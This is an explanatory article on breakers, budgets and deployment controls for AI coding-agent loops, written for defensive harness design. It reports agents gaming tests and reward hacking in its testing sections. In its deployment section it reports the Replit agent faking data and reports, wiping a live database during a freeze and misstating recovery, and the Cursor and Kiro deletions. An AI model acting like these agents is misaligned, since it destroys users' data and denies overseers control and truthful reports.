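Osmani's other condition for aborting is a change much larger than expected. If the developer expects about 400 lines, the limit might be 1,200. The count should leave out generated files, since adding one email library can change thousands of lines in the file that records exact package versions. The harness should measure the change from the commit where the task began. If it counts only uncommitted edits, an agent that commits often will never reach the limit. After the breaker trips, the harness can keep the branch and have the agent split the work into smaller tasks, which also makes each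 part easier to review.

ralphex runs each task in a fresh Claude Code session, followed by the plan's tests and other validation commands. By default it allows 50 task iterations. It can also kill a session that has produced no output for a set time, but users have to switch this on.

### Review

Review loops have no natural end if the reviewer can always find another fault. ralphex reviews code in three phases. First, five agents work in parallel to check for bugs, missed requirements, weak tests, needless complexity and outdated documentation. Claude verifies their findings, fixes the ones it confirms and commits the result. Then an external reviewer, Codex by default, raises issues, and Claude evaluates and fixes them until none remain open. Finally, two agents look only for critical or major problems, repeating the review until they find none.

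The external review stops after a fifth of the task limit, with a minimum of three rounds:

max(3, 50/5) = 10

With the default settings, this gives ten rounds. Raising the task limit to 100 also raises the review limit to 20, unless the user sets the review limit separately. ralphex's list of options has no separate limit for the final review.

ralphex can also detect a stalemate. With `--review-patience=3`, the external review ends after three consecutive rounds in which Claude has changed no files and made no commits. This catches a reviewer that keeps raising a point that Claude keeps rejecting. The option is off by default, and the page for version 0.7.2, *ralphex* (2026), doesn't list it. That version, from February, repeats the external review until Codex finds no open issues.

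The stalemate rule misses disagreements in which the author agent keeps giving in. Suppose a reviewer points out that a password reset link works twice, so the agent makes the link expire when someone opens it. The reviewer then notes that some mail filters open links automatically, which would disable the link before the customer sees it. The agent restores the old behaviour, and the reviewer repeats the first complaint. The code changes in every round, so the loop continues to its limit. The solution is to cancel the link when the customer sets a new password, but the agent may not find it by responding to one complaint at a time.

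To detect this, the harness can give each finding an identifier and record when it closes. If a closed finding returns, the harness shows the author agent both complaints together and asks for one change that satisfies both. If the finding returns again, a person decides. Matching findings can be hard because a reviewer may describe the same fault in new words. The file, the line and a reproducing test are more useful for matching than the wording.

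Even reviewers that never disagree can keep a loop going with false alarms. Suppose the code is fine, but each reviewing agent has a 20% chance of reporting a problem anyway. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five agents reports something is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

The loop would need three rounds on average before all five agents found nothing. With two agents, the chance that at least one finds something is 36%, and the average is about 1.6 rounds. ralphex's smaller final panel, which ignores minor issues, is therefore more likely to finish. A team can use the same idea in any review loop by requiring fixes only for serious findings and sending the rest to the developer as notes. It can then measure progress by how far the number of open serious findings falls.

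ralphex also narrows what the external reviewer sees. In the first round the reviewer gets all the changes on the branch, and in later rounds only uncommitted fixes. This reduces new complaints about old code, though a reviewer that sees only the fix may miss a conflict with the rest of the feature. When Codex does the implementation, ralphex skips the external review, because a model's review of its own work is a weak signal.

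In the mode that starts with the external review, ralphex goes on to the final review when the external reviewer finds no more problems or when the loop reaches its round limit. The harness should record which of these happened and list any open findings. Otherwise, a developer who sees that every phase has finished may think that the reviewers agreed.

### Testing: repeated failures and broken tests

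A failing test's results after each code change are useful evidence of whether the agent is making progress. If the test returns the same error after three different edits, the edits probably don't address the cause. A breaker that tracks individual tests can let an agent continue while it fixes one test after another, unlike a breaker that uses call fingerprinting.

A fix can also break something else. Suppose the agent makes an expired reset link fail by changing a shared function that compares dates. The link test now passes, but three tests for login sessions fail, and an agent that reruns only the link test won't notice. Liu and colleagues compared two successful runs on the same task and found that neither agent had run the project's existing tests. The harness should therefore run the full suite after each completed fix and compare each test's result with its result at the start.

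Tests can break briefly during a normal change, so the breaker shouldn't trip at once. If tests that used to pass are still failing after three attempts, the harness can return to the version with the best results and tell the agent which tests its approach broke. If the next approach breaks them too, the new requirement may conflict with the one those tests check, and a person should look at both.

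### Flaky tests

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. It may depend on timing, on a network connection or on the order in which tests run. Even rare failures add up in a large suite. If 200 tests each fail at random 0.5% of the time, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure per run is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ = 63%

When tests are flaky, a breaker that trips on any newly failing test would constantly trip by mistake. Flaky tests can also mislead the agent. If a test fails by chance and then passes by chance after the agent edits the code, the edit looks like a fix and stays in the code even though it fixed nothing.

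Before counting a failure, the harness can rerun the test several times without changing the code. If the results vary, it should mark the test as flaky and leave it out of the progress signal. But it shouldn't ignore the test, because the agent may have introduced an intermittent bug. For example, two reset requests that arrive at the same moment might sometimes produce the same link.

To check whether an agent's change makes a test fail intermittently, the harness can run the test 20 times on the original code and 20 times on the new code. If the test never fails on the original code but fails six times on the new code, the change is probably responsible. If the change had made no difference, all six failures would occur on the new code only about 1% of the time. Twenty runs can still miss a bug that appears once in a hundred runs.

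### When the agent changes the tests

Test results can also improve because the tests have got easier. Suppose 10 of the feature's 12 tests pass, and the agent deletes the other two. The pass rate goes from 83% to 100%, although the code is the same. If the breaker uses the number of passing tests instead, the agent can raise it from 10 to 15 by adding five tests that always pass.

*Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Agents passed by modifying the tests or by changing how the program compares values, so that a wrong answer could count as equal to the right one.

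An agent can weaken a test without editing the test file. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) defines tampering to include changes to sample data, stored copies of expected output and the markers that skip a test. A breaker should watch all of these and the test settings.

Liu and colleagues' phase labels wouldn't help here. Their program labels an edit to a test file as validation if the agent has already patched the code, so a run in which the agent patches the code and then deletes a failing assertion appears to follow the plan.

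Still, some tests need to change. The old test that expects "no account" for an unknown email address is wrong once the developer decides to hide which addresses have accounts. The developer also wants the agent to add tests for its own feature. The harness can allow new test files but halt when the agent deletes, skips or edits an existing test, and show a person the change. It can also keep a copy of the original tests where the agent can't edit them, and run that copy against the new code. If the person approves a changed test, the harness updates the copy.

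### Passing without working

Protected tests can still be incomplete. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much visible tests overstate the quality of an agent's code. It gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. Each task came with a written specification and visible tests that checked features one at a time. After the agent finished, hidden tests checked the same features in combination. The hidden tests added no requirements, and a reference program for each task passed both sets.

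In the password-reset example, visible tests might check that a customer can request a link and that a used link stops working. A hidden test would request two links, use the newer one and then try the older one.

Nearly all agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests. Claude Code scored about 43–48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. The gap was similar with three different outer loops, including a simple one modelled on Huntley's, in which each session improves the result of the last. More sessions didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew.

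The gap between visible and hidden test results tended to be larger on larger tasks. On tasks whose reference program was shorter than 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, which means the code passed every visible test and no hidden one. Size predicted the gap only roughly, though, with an R² of 0.21 in Zhao and colleagues' fit. Weaker models also tended to have larger gaps.

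Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose. In one of the blatant cases, an agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up stored answers to the test inputs. The gap also includes agents that built each feature properly but failed to make the features work together. The visible score doesn't distinguish these cases, and a breaker doesn't need to distinguish them. In both, the pass count rises, the breaker stays closed, and the loop ends in a false success.

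A pass count is therefore safer for detecting a lack of progress than for confirming success. If the number of original tests passing hasn't risen for many turns, the agent is probably stuck. If all of them pass, the harness should run some tests that the agent has never seen, preferably ones that use the whole feature as a customer would. It should report only whether they passed, because an agent that sees every hidden failure will soon write code for those tests too.

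### Do three test sessions mean the work is done?

Ralph for Claude Code treats a feature as complete after three test sessions in a row. Liu and colleagues' data give this rule some support, since solved runs nearly always ended in validation. They also examined repeated actions during validation by hand and found none that they considered inefficient. But unsolved runs can end in validation too, so an agent that is testing hasn't necessarily finished.

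The rule is wrong if the tests are failing. It can also conflict with the program's no-progress breaker, which has the same threshold of three sessions. If the agent only runs tests and edits nothing, the run could end as either finished or stuck, depending on which check the program makes first.

The completion rule can also end the loop too early when the agent is working well. If the task is to add tests to ten untested modules, every session is a test session, and the loop may end after the third module. In test-driven development, an agent might spend its first three sessions writing tests for the request page, the email and the reset page. The no-progress breaker would stay closed because the test files are changing, but the completion rule could end the loop before the agent had written any of the feature.

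The harness can separate these cases by looking at the results of the tests and at the to-do list:

| Result after three test sessions | Items left on the list | What the loop should do |
|---|---|---|
| All original and hidden tests pass | None | End as a success |
| All tests pass | Some | Start the next item |
| The same tests fail with the same errors | Any | Halt as stalled |
| Fewer tests fail after each session | Any | Continue within the hard limit |

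In test-driven work, new tests fail until the agent builds the feature, so the harness should start counting failures from the first implementation session.

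## Breakers at deployment

Most of the breakers described so far trip only after evidence builds up, such as three identical calls or five failed sessions, but at deployment a single call can do lasting harm. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task when it deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, and then its backups. Euronews (2026) quotes the founder, Jer Crane, as writing that the deletion took nine seconds. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the deletion took one call to the hosting provider, Railway, and caused a 30-hour outage.

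A detector with a threshold of three would have counted only one call, so it wouldn't have tripped. Even ralph-starter's rule for database migrations, which trips on the first failure, wouldn't have helped, because the deletion succeeded.

Deployment therefore needs checks that can refuse an action in advance, as well as breakers that limit the damage afterwards.

| Control | When it acts | What it stops | What it misses |
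|---|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials | Before | Changes that the agent's account has no right to make | Harm within the agent's own access |
| Dry run on a copy | Before | Migrations that fail or delete too much | Faults that appear only with real customers |
| Refusal of destructive commands | Before | Commands on a list | Commands whose names hide their effect |
| Approval | Before | Changes that a person recognises as wrong | Changes that look harmless |
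| Staged release | After | Faults spreading to every customer | Damage to shared data |
| Health checks | After | Versions that crash or don't respond | Versions that respond but do the wrong thing |
| Automatic rollback | After | A bad version staying in use | Effects outside the code |

### Checks before the action

Separate credentials are the strongest of these controls because nobody has to recognise a bad command. Willison recommends giving agents credentials for test or staging environments, where any damage stays contained. If the password-reset agent's account can write only to a staging database, none of its commands can delete the live customer table. The same limit has to apply to every credential the agent can find, including a key that someone left in a configuration file.

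Something still has to run the migration on the live database. The agent can propose it, and a separate program with its own credentials can apply it once a person approves. A dry run gives that person something to judge. The program runs the migration on a copy of the live database and reports the effect:

```
Migration   add table password_resets
Tables      1 added, 0 removed
Rows        0 changed, 0 deleted
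Old code    still passes its tests
```

If the report listed 48,000 deleted rows, the reviewer would know to refuse without reading the migration. The approval should apply only to the version the program tested, so the agent can't edit the migration afterwards.

Amazon Elastic Container Service (ECS), which runs applications on Amazon's cloud, can hold a release for approval. AWS's *Amazon ECS introduces pause and continue controls for service deployments* (2026) describes a pause that lasts until someone continues the deployment or rolls it back. If nobody responds within a set time of up to 14 days, ECS automatically continues or rolls back the deployment. For an agent's release, the automatic choice should be to roll back, so that a change doesn't go live without review.

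A list of forbidden commands is much weaker. It can block `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a database table, but it can miss a project script that does the same thing under a harmless-sounding name.

### How Amazon ECS halts a failing release

A team tells Amazon ECS how many copies of an application to keep running. AWS calls these copies "tasks", which are unrelated to the tasks people give to agents. In a rolling update, ECS replaces old copies with new ones. Before ECS had a circuit breaker, it would retry a failing deployment "in perpetuity", according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon ECS deployment circuit breaker*, creating a runaway loop with no language model involved.

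AWS's *How the Amazon ECS deployment circuit breaker detects failures* explains that the breaker now counts failures in two stages:

1. Until a new copy is running, every copy that fails to start adds one to the count.
2. Once at least one new copy is running, every copy that fails a health check adds one. A health check tests at regular intervals whether a copy responds properly.

When the count reaches the threshold, ECS marks the deployment as failed. If the team has turned on rollback, ECS returns to the most recent completed deployment. If there isn't one, it stops launching copies and the deployment stalls.

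By default, the threshold is half the desired number of copies, n, rounded up, with a minimum of 3 and a maximum of 200:

threshold = min(200, max(3, ⌈0.5n⌉))

| Desired copies | Half, rounded up | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 13 | 13 |
| 800 | 400 | 200 |

An application with one copy therefore rolls back after three failures, and one with 20 copies rolls back after 10. The minimum of three keeps a small application from rolling back because of a single bad start. AWS's *Amazon ECS improves deployment monitoring responsiveness for Amazon ECS services* (2024) announced a lower minimum for applications with fewer than 20 copies, which implies the old minimum was 10.

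The count normally returns to zero whenever a copy becomes healthy. Since July 2026, teams have been able to turn this reset off and choose their own threshold, according to AWS's *Amazon ECS now supports configurable deployment circuit breaker settings* (2026). Suppose an application needs 20 copies, ECS starts them one at a time, and each start has a 50% chance of failing. With the reset, the breaker trips only if ten starts fail in a row before 20 copies are healthy, which happens about 2% of the time. Without it, the breaker trips after ten failures in total, which happens about 97% of the time.

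Classmethod's *You can now specify thresholds and failure count methods* (2026) reports a test with a program that exits as soon as it starts. With two desired copies and the default settings, the breaker tripped after about five minutes. With a fixed threshold of two, it tripped after two to four minutes in three runs. There were too few runs to measure the difference precisely, but even a release that fails instantly can take minutes to trip the breaker.

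### When a harmful version looks healthy

AWS's *Why doesn't my Amazon ECS deployment roll back after it failed?* warns that the breaker may not trip if a copy starts, passes its health checks and then stops. The breaker would also miss a password-reset release that keeps running but sends each customer a hundred emails. To catch that, the team needs an alarm on what the feature does, such as the number of emails per customer or the share of reset links that work. ECS can roll back the release when such an alarm goes off.

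A canary release gives the alarm time to work. AWS describes sending 5–10% of traffic to the new version, watching it for a set period called the bake time, and then shifting the rest. The bake time should depend on how often customers use the new feature. If the application gets 200 reset requests an hour and 5% go to the new version, that version handles ten an hour. Suppose one request in ten fails. The chance of seeing at least one failure is

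1 − 0.9ⁿ

after n requests, which is about 16% in ten minutes, 65% in an hour and 96% in three hours. An alarm that needs several failures would take longer still.

### When the agent deploys again

An agent may respond to a failed release by editing the code and deploying again. What happens next depends on the timing:

| When the agent deploys again | Result |
|---|---|
| Before the breaker trips | The failures may never reach the threshold |
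| During the rollback | The new version can't start any copies or roll back |
| After the rollback | The failure count starts at zero, and the cycle can repeat |

The second result occurs because ECS marks the old version as in progress while restoring it, which temporarily leaves no completed deployment to return to.

Suppose the agent waits for each rollback to finish, and that tripping the breaker, rolling back and making the next edit take five minutes each. The agent can then deploy four times an hour, or 32 times in an eight-hour night. The ECS breaker works correctly each time, but it covers only a single deployment and doesn't limit how many times the agent redeploys.

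Every attempt is also another chance for a faulty version to pass the health checks. If each faulty version has a 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 48% for 32 faulty versions, compared with 6% for three. The risk may be higher, because an agent that sees only the health-check results can keep editing until the checks pass, or change the checks.

The program that carries out deployments should therefore limit how often the agent can use it. For example:

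```
for each deployment the agent requests:
    refuse if a deployment or rollback is in progress
    refuse if the last deployment ended under 30 minutes ago
    refuse if the agent has started 3 in the last 24 hours
    if the last 2 deployments rolled back:
        refuse until a person approves
    otherwise record the time and deploy
```

Refusing a deployment while another is in progress avoids the first two results in the table. The 30-minute gap gives slower faults time to appear. The 24-hour window is rolling because a count that resets at midnight would allow three deployments late in the evening and three more soon after midnight.

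The program should count deployments for each application and keep the record where the agent can't change it, so that starting a new session or branch doesn't reset the count. ECS sends an event whenever a deployment fails, so the count doesn't have to depend on the agent's report. The limit on deployments shouldn't apply to rollbacks or to people making urgent repairs.

The limit of three a day is a starting point, and a team that releases dozens of small changes a day would need a higher one. A false trip usually does little harm here, since the old version keeps running until someone looks at the new one. If the old version is broken, the breaker should alert the person on call when it refuses the new one.

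### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and hosts applications. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), his early posts were enthusiastic. Then he found that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. The Register dates this discovery to 18 July and TechTarget to 17 July.

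The agent then deleted the live database during a declared "code and action freeze". Heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports, citing Lemkin's screenshots, that the agent treated the database as empty and ran `npm run db:push` without permission. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. The records were real, although Heise notes that the app was a demo.

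The agent wrongly told Lemkin that it couldn't restore the data. On 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked. The next day, the agent again changed code during a freeze.

Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback tools and announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Heise adds that Lemkin was to receive compensation.

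When Lemkin questioned the agent, it produced the explanation that it had "panicked", which is weak evidence of the cause. It is better established that Replit used one database for previews, testing and the live app at the time, so an agent working on development code could change live data. The freeze was a set of instructions to the model, which Lemkin says he gave eleven times in capitals, and no program enforced it.

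Separate credentials would have stopped the deletion, whatever the agent's reason for running the command. The other controls are less certain:

- A repetition detector would have seen one command.
- A filter for destructive commands could easily have missed `npm run db:push`, which contains neither "delete" nor "drop".
- An approval prompt would have worked only if Lemkin had known what the command did.
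- A release breaker like the one in ECS would have had nothing to count, because the agent changed the database directly.

An enforced freeze would also have worked. During a freeze, the deployment program can reject every release and the database can revoke the agent's write access. SaaStr points out that a planning mode isn't quite the same, since it doesn't enforce the freeze once the user leaves that mode.

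Replit's agent can no longer change the live database but can read a read-only copy, according to Replit's *Development and production databases*. When a user publishes a new version, Replit flags database changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a copy of the database with the changes applied, and applies them to the live database only after the user approves. These protections are for databases that Replit manages. The agent may still be able to change an outside database if a developer has stored its password in the app's settings.

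### The AWS disruption and Kiro

In early 2026, the Financial Times linked a December 2025 disruption at AWS to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to The Decoder's summary, the agent decided to delete and recreate a system that customers used, causing a 13-hour outage. The Stack reports that a senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

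Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program uses). It says the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon also argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It has since required peer review for access to live systems.

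The two accounts also differ on whether there was a second incident. GeekWire says the newspaper reported at least two outages, and Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But The Decoder quotes Amazon as saying the second incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service", so a smaller incident may have happened elsewhere in the company.

The accounts of the December event are compatible, because an agent can choose a destructive fix and a role with too many permissions can allow it. Amazon is right that the permissions were at fault, but this doesn't show that a person would have been equally likely to delete the system. This question matters little for designing controls, because a narrower role would have stopped either an agent or a person.

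It is less clear whether peer review would have helped. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If a colleague approves access once and the agent then works alone for an hour, nobody reviews the decision to delete. The reviewer would need to see the proposed deletion.

### What a rollback can't undo

Rolling back a release brings back the old code, but its effects on data, customers and outside services remain.

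**Deleted data** can be recovered only from a backup. Replit's *Data recovery* states that an app and its database are restored separately, so the user has to restore the database, return the code to the matching version and publish again. Replit keeps 7 or 28 days of history for live databases, depending on the plan.

Restoring a database to an earlier point also discards the good changes made since then. Suppose a release starts corrupting a shop's customer records at 10:00 and someone notices at 14:00. If the shop takes 50 orders an hour, going back to 10:00 loses 200 orders, unless the team can copy them out first.

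Backups need separate credentials too, as the PocketOS case shows. Delaying deletion also helps protect data. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that when a user deletes a project or storage volume from the dashboard, Railway waits 48 hours before erasing it. Agents tend to use Railway's API instead of the dashboard, and a call to that API deleted PocketOS's data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway recovered the data and extended its delayed deletion. A delay gives people time to cancel if someone gets an alert and the agent can't end the delay early.

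**Database migrations** can make a rollback harmful. Suppose the password-reset release renames the column `email` to `login_email`. When the breaker restores the old code, that code queries `email`, which no longer exists, so nobody can log in. The health checks may still pass if they only load the home page.

Teams usually solve this by splitting the change into steps that work with both versions of the code. They add the new column, copy the data, and keep both columns up to date while they release the new code. They remove the old column days later, when they no longer expect to roll back. Adding a separate table for reset links is safer because the old code ignores it. On Replit, renaming a column deletes its contents unless the user confirms that the change is a rename.

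**Sent messages** cannot be recalled. A second email can apologise for the first, but customers may already have acted on it. The email service can enforce a limit, such as three password reset emails per address per hour, which holds even if the new code is wrong. For less urgent messages, such as newsletters, the application can hold each batch for ten minutes so that an alarm can cancel it. That delay would annoy someone waiting to log in.

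**Exposed secrets** have to be replaced, as Replit advises for connection strings. If the agent prints the live database password in a public log, a stranger may copy it before the team deletes the log, so the team also has to check what anyone did with the old password. A later rollback can cause an outage if the old release stores the old password in its settings. Keeping secrets outside the release avoids this, because both versions read the current password.

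## How limits in different phases combine

Suppose a team sets a limit for every phase of the password-reset task. The agent may write two plans, make five implementation attempts per plan, go through three review rounds per attempt and run four test cycles per round. Each limit looks modest, but the loops are nested, so together they allow

2 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 120

test cycles. If each cycle is one agent run and costs $2, the task can cost $240. If the harness also starts separate runs for planning, implementation and review, that adds up to 42 more, and the maximum rises to $324. These numbers are illustrative, as are all the limits, prices and error rates in the password-reset examples that follow.

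Raising each of the four limits by one would triple the number of test cycles, to 360. Most tasks would never come near the maximum because a success ends the loops early, but a stuck task can reach it, since a single problem such as a missing mail server can make every cycle fail. The arrangement would pass a check for bound coverage because every loop has a limit.

Retries inside a run also multiply. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a harness that tries a failing model request three times in each of six rounds, for up to 18 attempts in total. Each wait between rounds resets the count of three, so only a cap on the number of waits and an overall deadline limit the total. In a test with constant overload, the harness stopped retrying after about 260 seconds, although its display still showed a ten-minute deadline.

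Macedo's tool for writing loop specifications caps the product of nested limits. It also forbids an inner loop from starting the loop that called it, because that would allow unlimited nesting.

### One budget for the whole task

If all phases share a $60 budget, the task can have at most 30 runs at $2 each. Each phase's own limit still applies.

A single total limit doesn't stop the first phase that gets stuck from using the whole budget. *R³-Bench* (2026) gives an example in which an agent had ten actions to divide among six programming problems. It used all ten on one problem, didn't solve it, and never tried the other five. With hindsight, eight actions could have solved four of the problems. The password-reset agent could spend $60 on implementation and leave nothing for testing.

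The team can avoid this by dividing the budget:

| Part of the budget | Illustrative amount | Runs at $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | $4 | 2 |
| Implementation | $20 | 10 |
| Review | $8 | 4 |
| Testing, reserved | $16 | 8 |
| Handover, reserved | $4 | 2 |
| Common pool | $8 | 4 |

Deployment isn't included, because releases need limits of their own.

When a phase finishes, the harness moves its unspent money to the common pool. If work later returns to that phase, the phase draws on the pool. No earlier phase can use the $20 reserved for testing and handover. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) also returns unspent money to a pool, and suggests holding back 10–15% of the total budget for coordination and unexpected costs. The $8 pool here is 13% of the budget.

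A worked example in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) shows why a parent agent needs a reserve. Before the first model call, the system checks that the helper agents' budgets add up to no more than the parent's. Retries also draw on the parent's budget. In the example, three helpers receive all of the parent's 30 iterations and 100 calls, but only 160,000 of its 500,000 tokens. This allocation passes the check but leaves the parent no iterations or calls for its own work, which also counts toward its limit.

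Runs will probably use the handover reserve regularly. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) reports that nearly half the runs in some configurations from earlier research ended at the cost limit or with an error. The reserve can also cover a small overrun. In one of Ye and Tan's 50 trials, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it.

If several sessions run at once, the harness has to lock the shared spending total while it checks and updates it, so that two sessions can't both spend the last $2. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested locking with a parent agent that delegated work to several others. Spending exceeded the limit in all 30 runs with an unlocked counter and in none with a locked one.

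Reserving money before each call can tie up much more than the call costs. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost, so a $0.50 call would tie up $2–3 until it returned. Counting tokens with the provider's tokenizer brought the reservation close to the actual cost, but added about one to two seconds per call.

### When work returns to an earlier phase

Budgets limit the damage from a cycle between phases, but the harness can detect one sooner by counting. Suppose a failed test sends the password-reset task back to implementation, and each phase resets its counter when work enters it:

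| Step | Implementation attempts (limit 5) | Test cycles (limit 4) | Returns in the whole task (limit 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Test fails | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Implementation again | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Test fails | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Implementation again | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Test fails | 1 | 1 | 3, breaker trips |

The two phase counters never get past one, so without the last column the cycle could continue until the money ran out. Hou and colleagues found a similar reset in LiteRAG's uncapped planning code. When a later check rejects a plan that parsed correctly, the program resets its success flag and asks the model again. Joshi warns of code paths that continue a run without increasing its step counter, so the run never reaches its limit.

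The remedy is a record for the whole task that survives phase changes:

```
load the task's record, or create one if the task is new

before each agent run:
    halt if the run could exceed the money open to its phase

when work enters a phase:
    reset that phase's own counters
    if the phase is planning:
        halt if task.plans = 2
        add 1 to task.plans
    if work came from a later phase:
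        add 1 to task.returns
        halt if task.returns = 3
    save the record
```

The harness should keep the record where the agent can't edit it and restarts don't clear it. It should also add the cost of any helper agent to the task that started it, as Joshi's harness does.

A limit of three returns to implementation could cause a false trip if each return fixes another of the original tests. The harness can leave a return out of the count when the number of passing original tests has reached a new high, since the $60 limit still applies.

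A fresh start can be worth more than several further attempts in the same session. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models the effect of a failed attempt that stays in the agent's context and makes the next one less likely to succeed. If the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and each later one with probability p₁, the chance of success within K attempts is

p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹]

With p₀ = 40% and p₁ = 10%, the chance that at least one of five attempts in the same context succeeds is 61%. With two attempts, each in a clean context, the chance is 64% if their outcomes are independent. A clean context doesn't help if the plan itself is wrong, so in that case the work should return to planning.

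### How false trips accumulate

Every extra breaker can also halt a healthy run. If five breakers each halt 5% of healthy runs, and their errors are independent, together they halt

1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

If the task returns to planning and goes through all five breakers again, the figure rises to 40%, assuming the errors are still independent.

Five breakers that each wrongly halt 5% of runs will together wrongly halt anywhere from 5%, if they all make their mistakes on the same runs, to 25%, if their mistakes never overlap. Real breakers probably fall somewhere in between, because one slow test suite can exceed a time limit and also make the agent look as if it has stopped making progress. This overlap means fewer runs are wrongly halted, but breakers that make the same mistakes may also miss the same stuck runs, so adding another gives less protection than it seems to.

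A team can limit false trips by setting a total allowance and dividing it among its breakers. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) divides an allowance for errors in multi-stage reasoning, giving each stage a share proportional to its number of steps. Similarly, a team that accepts false trips in 5% of healthy runs could allow each of its five breakers to trip falsely in 1%. The total then can't exceed 5%, however the false trips are correlated, but the stricter thresholds will miss more stuck runs.

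Another way to combine breakers is to halt only when at least two trip. With five breakers, the same 5% error rates and independent errors, this lowers false trips from 22.6% to 2.3%. If each breaker independently catches half of the stuck runs, the share caught falls from 97% to 81%. A second trip adds little evidence if both breakers rely on the same signal, such as an unchanged error message and an unchanged number of passing tests. A hard spending limit should halt the run on its own.

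A breaker's first response also doesn't have to be a halt:

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | One weak signal, and the next step is easy to undo | The agent reads the same file a third time |
| Correct | The harness knows what went wrong | An edit fails, so the harness shows the current text |
| Halt | A hard limit, a fault that survives correction, or an action that can't be undone | The email error stays the same after three different edits |

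Ye and Tan suggest a warning when 80% of a budget is used. For the $20 implementation share, the warning would come at $16, with two runs left.

### Layered limits compared with a single limit

A brief search found no published study that compares layered breakers with a single global limit on coding agents. The closest evidence is a simulation of purchasing agents in *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026). Each of 50 agents had a limit of $50,000 per order and a limit on how often it could buy, and the company would accept a total risk of $250,000. When a price alert led many agents to buy at once, every order was within its limits, but the total risk averaged 2.4 times the amount the company would accept. With 1,000 agents, it was 48 times that amount. A shared budget that charged each order in advance kept the total risk within the company's limit in all 300 runs.

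Mohammadi also tested a budget inside the shared one. When one group of agents tried to spend too much, capping that group at 60% of the total raised the share of other agents' orders that went through from 48% to 89%. This supports setting phase limits inside a task budget. A breaker that halted all agents once losses reached the limit did worse than charging in advance. With a delay in observing losses, total losses reached 2.2 times the limit. But the simulation has no plans, tests or returned work, so its percentages don't apply to a coding task.

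*Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) comes close to isolating the effect of adding a subtask limit to a total limit. In a simulated household, its agents could make 15 tool calls per subtask and 75 in total, while a baseline agent had only the total limit. But the agents also organised their work differently, so a difference in results can't be attributed to the limits alone. In a finance benchmark, the subtask limit and the total limit were both 20 calls, so the subtask limit could never trip first.

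Ye and Tan tested limits on a pair of coding agents, one that wrote programs and one that reviewed them. On 70 problems, the agents used an average of 34,606 tokens with a limit of six rounds and no token limit, and 3,461 with a limit of three rounds and 50,000 tokens. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the test compared tight limits with loose ones, and the agents with tight limits also received updates on their remaining budget. A direct test of phase limits would give the same agent the same tasks and total budget, with and without those limits.

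### The password-reset task from start to finish

Here is the whole arrangement at work on one task. Every number is illustrative, and every run costs $2.

| Phase | What happens | Runs | Total spent | Common pool afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The agent plans to send email through a mail server on the same machine | 1 | $2 | $10 |
| Implementation | It builds the feature; after three failed edits to one file, the harness shows it the current text, and the next edit works | 4 | $10 | $22 |
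| Review | The reviewer finds that a link works twice, the agent fixes it, and a second review passes | 3 | $16 | $24 |
| Testing | 11 of 12 tests pass, but the email test returns "connection refused" after three different edits; **the breaker trips** | 4 | $24 | $24 |
| Planning again | The agent finds that the machine has no mail server and plans to use an outside email service | 1 | $26 | $22 |
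| Implementation again | It rewrites the email code | 3 | $32 | $16 |
| Review again | The reviewer finds one serious fault, and the agent fixes it | 2 | $36 | $12 |
| Testing again | The email test now reports a missing access key, and the agent can't find one | 2 | $40 | $12 |
| Handover | The harness saves the work and asks the model for a short diagnosis | 1 | $42 | $12 |

The first trip sends the agent back to planning because three different edits haven't changed the error, which suggests that the plan is based on a wrong assumption. The harness saves the branch and starts a fresh session with the error and the test results. The second round of planning, implementation and review spends $12 from the pool, while testing still has money in its own reserve.

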